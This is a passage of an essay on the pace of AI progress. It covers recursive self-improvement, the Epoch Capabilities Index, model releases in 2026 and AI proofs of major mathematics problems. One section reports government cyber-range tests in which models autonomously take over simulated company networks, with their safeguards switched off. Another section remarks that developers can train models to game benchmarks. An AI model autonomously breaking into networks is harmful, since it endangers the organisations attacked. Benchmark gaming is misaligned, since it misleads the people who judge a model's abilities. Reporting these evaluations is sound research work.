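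Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) draws on the same economic model but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

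The gap between the two estimates is easier to understand in terms of productivity, so the table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to different productivity gains over the same 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 sustains itself) | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
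| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |

Naam's range corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate such gains. But most of those workers were not building frontier models, so their answers may be weak evidence of the gain at frontier AI companies.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. With a twofold gain, each would have added 9 percent, still too low. The estimates therefore suggest that the loop did not sustain itself over the period as a whole, but they can't show how close it was to doing so by the end. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November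 2026 METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they previously would have in two, mostly thanks to AI. Even before that, Cunningham and colleagues thought that the effect per point was rising.

Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, conclude in METR's July 2026 note *Economics of recursive self improvement* that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They write that shortages of data, training runs, computing power and experiments might make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They want companies to publish more data, because the most uncertain number is how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

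The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects self-improvement to produce superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive at real jobs. His forecast therefore requires AI to overcome a weakness that a longer time horizon might not reveal.

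Even a loop that never sustains itself would still speed up progress. At a strength of 0.56, it adds to the contributions of new chips, more data and human researchers, and those contributions could be enough for the direct version of the argument. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects, with or without an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubts that the debate about AI safety should depend on whether one happens.

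## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the surprise releases of 2026

The leading AI models score nearly full marks on most benchmarks within a few years of their release, and sometimes within months. To track progress for longer, the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Researchers can also use the index to check whether the AI models that surprised people in 2026 were ahead of the trend.

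### Comparing models that took different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both in points on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. This is the formula for chess ratings with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope. Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks:

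| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 140, slope 0.1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 155, slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, ability 130 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Middle model, ability 145 | 62% | 12% |
| New model, ability 160 | 88% | 73% |

Suppose the old model took only the easy benchmark and the new model only the hard one. Their scores of 27 and 73 percent can't be compared directly, but the middle model took both benchmarks. Its scores put it 5 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 15 points harder. The old model is 10 points below the easy benchmark and the new model is 5 points above the hard one, so the two models are 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 points apart.

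This example takes the slopes as given, but in practice a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The program does not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise of the scores over time is a finding and not an assumption.

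### What a point is worth

The benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. If it had set GPT-5 at 170, the same progress would amount to twice as many points a year. Because the starting point is also arbitrary, a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

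For the same reason, a straight line on the index does not clearly show exponential growth or any other kind. As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year, while the score on any one benchmark follows a sigmoid. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched, so linear growth in points meant exponential growth in hours. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR measured for models released since 2023.

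Ho and colleagues suggest judging the gap between two models by comparing it with a familiar gap. GPT-5 is about 24 points above the original GPT-4, so a model at 174 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. They admit that this is vague. Someone who has used both models knows roughly how much better GPT-5 is, but can't infer from that which tasks a model two such steps further on could do.

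No score on the index marks superintelligence. The scale has no maximum, and its two reference points are AI models, so it has no built-in human level. If the best models' scores keep rising by 14 points a year, they would pass 200 around the end of 2028, but nobody knows whether a model at 200 would outperform the best scientists or only the best exam candidates.

The index also gets less reliable when models score near the top of its benchmarks. Under the formula, only an infinitely able model would be expected to score 100 percent, so Epoch AI counts a perfect score as 99.9 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9 percent by itself implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99 percent would imply 44 points. A model's results on other benchmarks limit the effect on its overall score, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100%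 scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of cutoff still matters. A superintelligence would have this problem on every benchmark at once.

A single number also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and got 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

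Still, the index contains more information than a typical benchmark. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons for models they had left out of the calculation. The index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that the index measures something real, but the evidence mostly concerns software because most of METR's tasks do.

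### From 6 points a year to 14

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In September 2026, it instead divided the models by type and found gains of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 a year for the record-setting reasoning models since o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

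The change included a jump as well as a steeper slope. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI considers the evidence for an acceleration strong but cannot say exactly how large it was. Of the eight kinds of curve it compared, a pair of straight lines, one for each type of model, predicted later scores best overall. On any single measure, however, several curves that keep getting steeper did about as well. The division into two types is also imperfect, because companies began to train models to reason at about the same time as they started using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power per question.

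WeirdML, one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to write a working machine-learning program without outside tools. The result may reflect the fact that companies have not focused their training on work under such tight limits. However, there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

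If a straight line since 2024 is right, it counts against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, because a steady gain of 14 points a year, at 5 points per doubling, keeps the doubling time constant. AI progress would then have changed speed once, when companies adopted a new training method, and stayed steady for the next two years.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and attracted attention mainly for its skill at hacking. The blogger Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that "it feels like an acceleration". Anthropic surveyed 18 of its researchers about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. None had thought this possible for Opus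 4.6. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question further.

Epoch AI had not published a score for the model, but outside analysts estimated one of about 161 from Anthropic's figures, and Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. The fair comparison is with the trend before the release. A straight line through the 11 models that set records from September 2024 to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year and gives these results:

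| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Earlier trend | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 156.5 | 1 month behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early April | about 161 | 158.8 | 2 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.4 | 2 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 161.1 | 1 month ahead |

Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 3 points in either direction, so a lead of two months could easily be noise. Mythos Preview's score on the index was roughly on trend, and an OpenAI model matched it within weeks.

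Anthropic's version of the index showed a much larger jump, about six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed that this version included more programming and agent tasks. But a reader replied that both results came from the same scores, and that the outside estimate only converted them for comparison with other companies' models. The table suggests that the conversion matters because Opus 4.6 was behind the industry's best models. The 6 points between it and Mythos Preview equal about five months of progress at the usual rate, but some of those points only brought Anthropic level with its competitors.

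The score was also less certain than usual. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, notes that most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level. Those benchmarks could show that the model was above their level, but not how far above.

Todd also proposed a test in advance. Based on Anthropic's scores, he expected Mythos Preview to have a time horizon of about six hours at 80 percent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours, double the previous record but only about half of what a sharp acceleration implied.

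Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes Fable 5, released in June, as a "Mythos-level model", so it provides a second data point. It was also close to the trend, though its safeguards interfered with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks went to an older model instead of Fable 5 when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own set of ten benchmarks. If something similar happened on Epoch AI's benchmarks, Fable 5's score is slightly too low.

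People who cared about computer security still had good reason to be alarmed by the hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate index for cybersecurity, which includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A model can therefore be on trend in general ability and far ahead of the trend at breaking into computers.

### Simulated networks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview also became the first model to beat one of the simulated company networks of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In these tests, a model tries to take over a network without human help. The network that Mythos Preview beat was small and weakly defended. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6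 Sol, released in July, had never beaten that network.

The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The perfect record is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company than it seems. But the change from never succeeding to always succeeding is still striking, especially since Lee puts GPT-6 Astra only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index, at 166 compared with 162.

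The formula shows how both can be true. Suppose "never" means a success rate of 5 percent and "always" means 95 percent. A gain of 4 points moves a model from one to the other only if the test has a slope of about 1.5. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML. With those slopes, the same 4 points raise a model's score by at most 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI, from 40 to 60 percent, and by at most 8 on WeirdML, from 46 to 54 percent.

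A benchmark usually has a shallow slope because its tasks differ in difficulty, so a slightly better model solves only a few more of them. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to small differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a much wider range but is noisier, because it has few questions at each level. A single network is an extreme case of the first kind, because it is one task at one level of difficulty and the model has to complete a whole chain of steps to pass.

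So the result does not require a sudden jump in general ability. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was on Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches that level in late September 2026. However, the general index can't rule out a sudden jump in hacking ability. Counting how many of the steps each earlier model completed would be a better test. If GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed near the end, someone tracking that count could have predicted the result. The improvement between July and the autumn was much more abrupt if it usually failed at the start.

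### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling it "almost" AGI. Mowshowitz recommends it for very hard or very long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. One would expect this if most people's requests, like the questions on an easy benchmark, are ones the older model already handles well.

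This time the broad index also rose above its trend. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The trend line Epoch AI published in September gives about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent chance that the next record would be between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend, at the top of the expected range. Mythos Preview, which seemed the greater shock to many, had been perhaps two months ahead.

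Part of the lead may come from a new way of calculating the index, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced five days before the release. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between Lee's analysis and the newsletter, though new test results could also have contributed. If the new method added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, the model was only about two and a half months ahead of the September trend.

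*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index eight days after the release. High scores from two companies are better evidence of a faster trend than a high score from one, because a single model can be a lucky outlier. But Epoch AI scored both models with the new method, so an error in that method would affect both scores.

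In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. On this account, OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so only in late 2025. OpenAI set most of the records after its speed-up, so its trend looked like the whole industry's. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, it was faster again after both, and it caught up. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled could then be the delayed effect of reasoning training, rather than a sign that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

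Epoch AI's scores fit this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The exact rates depend on which models are compared, and Anthropic's earlier pace of 13 points a year was already close to the industry's. The explanation also doesn't account for why Anthropic sped up a year later than OpenAI, even though Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025.

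If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time event, the best score should rise in a straight line from here, at Anthropic's rate of perhaps 22 points a year instead of 14. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rise should keep getting steeper. Two or three record scores at the end of 2026 are too few to show which is happening.

Hong's tests also show that a record score on the index is weak evidence about premise 3. She gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores ever recorded on the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one employer with its own way of working, and a new employee might also fall short at first, but its standard is far below superintelligence.

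## AI in mathematics, from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. In 2021, language models failed nearly all the high-school competition problems that researchers gave them. By late November 2026, AI had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000.

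### Three years early on MATH

MATH is a benchmark of high-school competition problems on which the best model of 2021 scored 6.9 percent. That year, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, as of each June from 2022 to 2025 (reviewed in *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters expected a MATH score of 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called this "much faster than predicted".

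The forecasters had expected gains of about 11 points a year, but Minerva gained 43 points in one year, so its score came about three years early. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. This comparison uses the forecasters' rate because MATH was too new to have a trend.

Steinhardt then made new forecasts for 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly lower than he had expected. After one bad miss, he had corrected his estimate of the pace, at least for a year.

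### FrontierMath and the Olympiad

Epoch AI launched a much harder benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped build it, according to Digital Applied (2026), and the best models at the time solved under 2 percent of the problems. Epoch AI later added even harder problems, called Tier 4.

| Model | Period | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Record before GPT-5.2 Pro | | 19% |
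| GPT-5.2 Pro | early 2026 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 98% |

The first two scores come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the next two from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The table exaggerates the rise in spring because Epoch AI revised FrontierMath between measurements, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Digital Applied infers that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

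OpenAI also had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so it could have trained its models on them. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen and only 5 of the 28 that it had access to. In late 2025, only 23 percent of LEAP's experts expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result immensely impressive, but said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

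Extending METR's curve would have supported this caution. Sixteen months passed between the Olympiad and the Riemann proof, or 4.4 doublings at 3.6 months each. Those doublings would have raised the time horizon from 1.5 hours to about 33 hours. On that projection, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859 should have been far out of reach.

### From Erdős problems to famous conjectures

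The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems of very uneven difficulty. AI began to solve some of them in early 2026. The first solutions were easy to discount, because nobody had tried very hard to solve some of the problems and the literature already contained something similar for others. That spring Bhattacharya, in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, reported a more impressive case, in which Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with a ChatGPT subscription, had solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem by a method that experts thought was new.

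In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum was only slightly larger than n, but the model found arrangements with far more such pairs. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper on this result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's best journals, "without any hesitation".

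In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite permutations cannot approximate. Another showed that when every pair of points is joined by a link in one of k colours, the number of points needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially in k. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see the colouring problem solved in his lifetime. He still doubted that models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced many more results.

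Three more famous results followed in the autumn.

In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even if the fluid's initial motion and the outside force on it are both smooth. GPT-6 Astra then wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used AI to prove that blow-up can happen with no outside force.

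In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method of solving a problem called 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to determine whether a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. The AI found a method whose time grows more slowly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

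In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. This means that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean determines whether each step of a proof follows from the last. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, which is much less work than reading the proof.

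### Did anyone see it coming?

After the first miss, forecasts of test scores were often good, but forecasts of what the models would achieve outside the tests were much too low.

| Event | Result | Earlier forecast | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 50.3% | 52% in June 2025 | 3 years early |
| MATH, June 2023 | 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast | 50th percentile | about on time |
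| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | yes | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | early |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40.7% | 40% | on time |
| First Millennium problem solved by AI | September 2026 | December 2035 (Metaculus median) | 9 years early |

The last comparison is a little unfair because the Metaculus question is strictly worded. Its forecasters gave a 26.5 percent chance of a solution before 2030.

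Discussing LEAP's looser question in an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that one of the seven problems had already been solved, though the interviewer thought this was weak evidence. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4 percent a year, which gives about an 8 percent chance of another within two years and 18 percent within five. LEAP's medians of 10 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030 are roughly what someone would predict from the human record alone, so the forecasters seem to have given little weight to AI's rapid progress on benchmarks.

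People much closer to the work also expected breakthroughs later than they came. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said in August that the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)". Navier–Stokes was solved one month later. The same article supposed that a successor to Astra would solve the Riemann hypothesis "next year", but it took about three months. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* reports that Anthropic had published a failed attempt by Claude, also in August. Goldberg, an Oxford computer scientist, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) of not believing that AI could solve major problems until seeing it happen at the end of July. By September, a single prompt was enough to solve some problems that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve.

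In a Nature feature from before the breakthroughs, Litt had also wondered why AI was not already making big discoveries, given its superhuman knowledge of the literature and its strong reasoning. He was right that AI lacked something it might soon gain.

### A surprise or a discontinuity?

AI Impacts' formula requires a measure with an earlier rate of progress. One candidate is the number of Millennium problems solved. The count was one after 26 years, then rose to three within eleven weeks. At the old rate, two more solutions would have taken 52 years, so this was a discontinuity of about 50 years. However, the discontinuity was not robust, because one earlier solution is too few to establish a trend.

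On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, the best models of that autumn were at most five months ahead of the trend. Aircraft had broken the Atlantic speed record in the same way. AI also progressed through harder and harder problems during 2026, from obscure Erdős problems to the unit distance conjecture, then to ten major results and then to Navier–Stokes, with one to four months between the later steps. Someone watching this sequence could reasonably have expected a Millennium problem soon. The Riemann hypothesis looks most clearly ahead of schedule, since mathematicians widely considered it one of their hardest problems.

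A mathematician quoted by Howlett, in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, compared the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Money partly determined the timing in both cases, though the mathematician may not have had that in mind. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as crediting a "step change" in an internal model, so the quality of the model mattered as well as the number of agents.

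The agents also had human work to build on. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. By then, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for almost a year, using AI heavily, and Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work. Guillen notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026) that Buckmaster in turn gave considerable credit to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

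### Why proofs suit machines

Mathematics is close to ideal for training reasoning models because a computer can check the answers. Checking whether a proof in Lean is valid takes little computing time, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. Developers can therefore let a model attempt millions of problems without paying an expert to mark them.

In 2025, it was uncertain how far this method would go. *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that it worked beyond a modest amount of training, or that its gains extended far beyond competition mathematics and coding. The 2026 results partly resolved that uncertainty, as reasoning models moved from competition problems to research, though in a field where computers can still check the answers.

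Cheap checking also helps after training. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Here are the results for 10,000 attempts:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% |

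With enough attempts, a model can go from hopeless to likely to succeed even while each attempt almost always fails. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, whereas real agents share ideas and repeat each other's mistakes. But it helps explain why the time horizon was such a poor guide to the Riemann hypothesis. METR measures how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, while a mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success. Without a checker, someone would have to find the one correct proof among 10,000 attempts.

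### Questions, fields and understanding

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that proof is only one layer of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and programs such as Mathematica later took over most symbolic manipulation. Each time, mathematicians moved on to other work. Ord thinks that if AI takes over proof, the more important work of asking the right questions and opening new fields will remain.

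Ord argues that a good mathematician must find the important questions without looking at most of the others. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one every microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burn out. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can find the important questions. Nobody has a good benchmark for this skill, and without one, developers have no automatic reward for training AI in it.

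He also tries to measure how much of the work is already done once a question is posed. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question of whether it is true already contains 299 of them, and the answer adds one. But this measures the length of the statement, not how hard it was to pose the question or answer it. Riemann's question, for example, was posed in a single short paper but took 167 years to answer.

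The argument is more persuasive for new fields. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, and Ord thinks somebody could have explained curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. Yet people took two thousand years to think of these ideas. If the hard part was having the idea, a machine that excels at proofs might not produce new fields any sooner. Ord allows that AI may soon learn to invent fields too.

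In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a related objection in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could harm mathematics. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, because people could not solve it otherwise. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until students could learn from it.

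This objection bears on premise 1. Famous problems were a good measure of mathematical ability in humans because people who could solve them tended to have other abilities too, such as explaining an idea and seeing where else it applies. AI may solve such problems without having these other abilities. However, the medallists are mainly worried about what happens to mathematics, and a machine that proves theorems without adding to anyone's understanding can still be superhuman at proving theorems.

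Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept proofs that no single person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which spans thousands of pages. A whole community may be needed to interpret an AI's proof, but in his view that need not be a defect.

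### Patel's analogy with AI research

Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he observes that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He argues that lacking these abilities may therefore matter even less in AI research.

The reason is that mathematicians and AI companies have different aims. Mathematicians want to understand, so the idea of a group or a coordinate grid is worth more to them than the answers to a thousand obscure conjectures. AI companies want models that are smarter or cheaper to train. They care much more about whether a new method works than about why, and Patel notes that deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Working through a long list of small, well-defined problems would therefore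 be extremely valuable to them. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and an AI researcher he knows thinks somebody could have assembled the rest two years earlier. AI has been doing this kind of work in mathematics, combining known ideas with great persistence.

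One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining a metric that models cannot game, rather than in improving it. Patel answered that good metrics already exist. Companies can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods that work on one task tend to work on others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

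The analogy is weaker where it depends on cheap checking, because experiments use scarce chips. Suppose each test occupies 1 percent of a company's chips for a day. The company can then run only 100 tests a day, so if 10,000 agents have one idea each, testing them all will take 100 days. Patel and a student, for example, spent between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000 on computing to answer the single question of whether better data or better network designs explain more of the progress in pre-training since 2019. They found that data explained more. Checking an ordinary proof in Lean, by comparison, costs almost nothing.

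Experiments also give noisier results than a proof checker. If a company tests 1,000 useless changes to its training method and keeps every one that appears to help by at least two standard errors, it will keep about 23 by chance. Repeating the tests would remove most of these but would take more computing power.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to the general form of this objection. It argues that extra thinking can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than labour can replace equipment in other industries, and that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power will not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages. This is plausible where better thinking would avoid badly designed experiments, which are common in any research group, but it is uncertain how much waste there is to remove.

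Mathematicians' experience also shows how the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the others. The pseudonymous writer dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet estimates a productivity gain of only about 50 percent. Eliminating a third of the work and leaving the rest unchanged would produce the same gain. The remaining work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and understanding the results. dynomight suspects that a new way of working could be much faster, even with a human involved.

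AI companies can give up some of this understanding, but perhaps not all of it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people cannot separate understanding from usefulness, because without enough understanding they don't know what to ask for. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects the same difficulty in AI research. He thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering within a few years, which will make experiments far easier and leave good ideas as the scarce part. Models also lagged behind people on METR's judgment tasks, which is consistent with his view.

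The arrival of reasoning models is a useful test of Patel's view. Before then, the obvious metric to improve was the first one he lists, how accurately a model predicts unseen text. A large team of automated researchers told to improve that metric would have built better versions of GPT-4.5. The cheaper o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics because OpenAI had decided to reward correct answers instead. Patel could fairly say that a broader set of metrics would have revealed the new method's value as soon as somebody tried it, but somebody still had to decide it was worth trying.

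## AI research speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI

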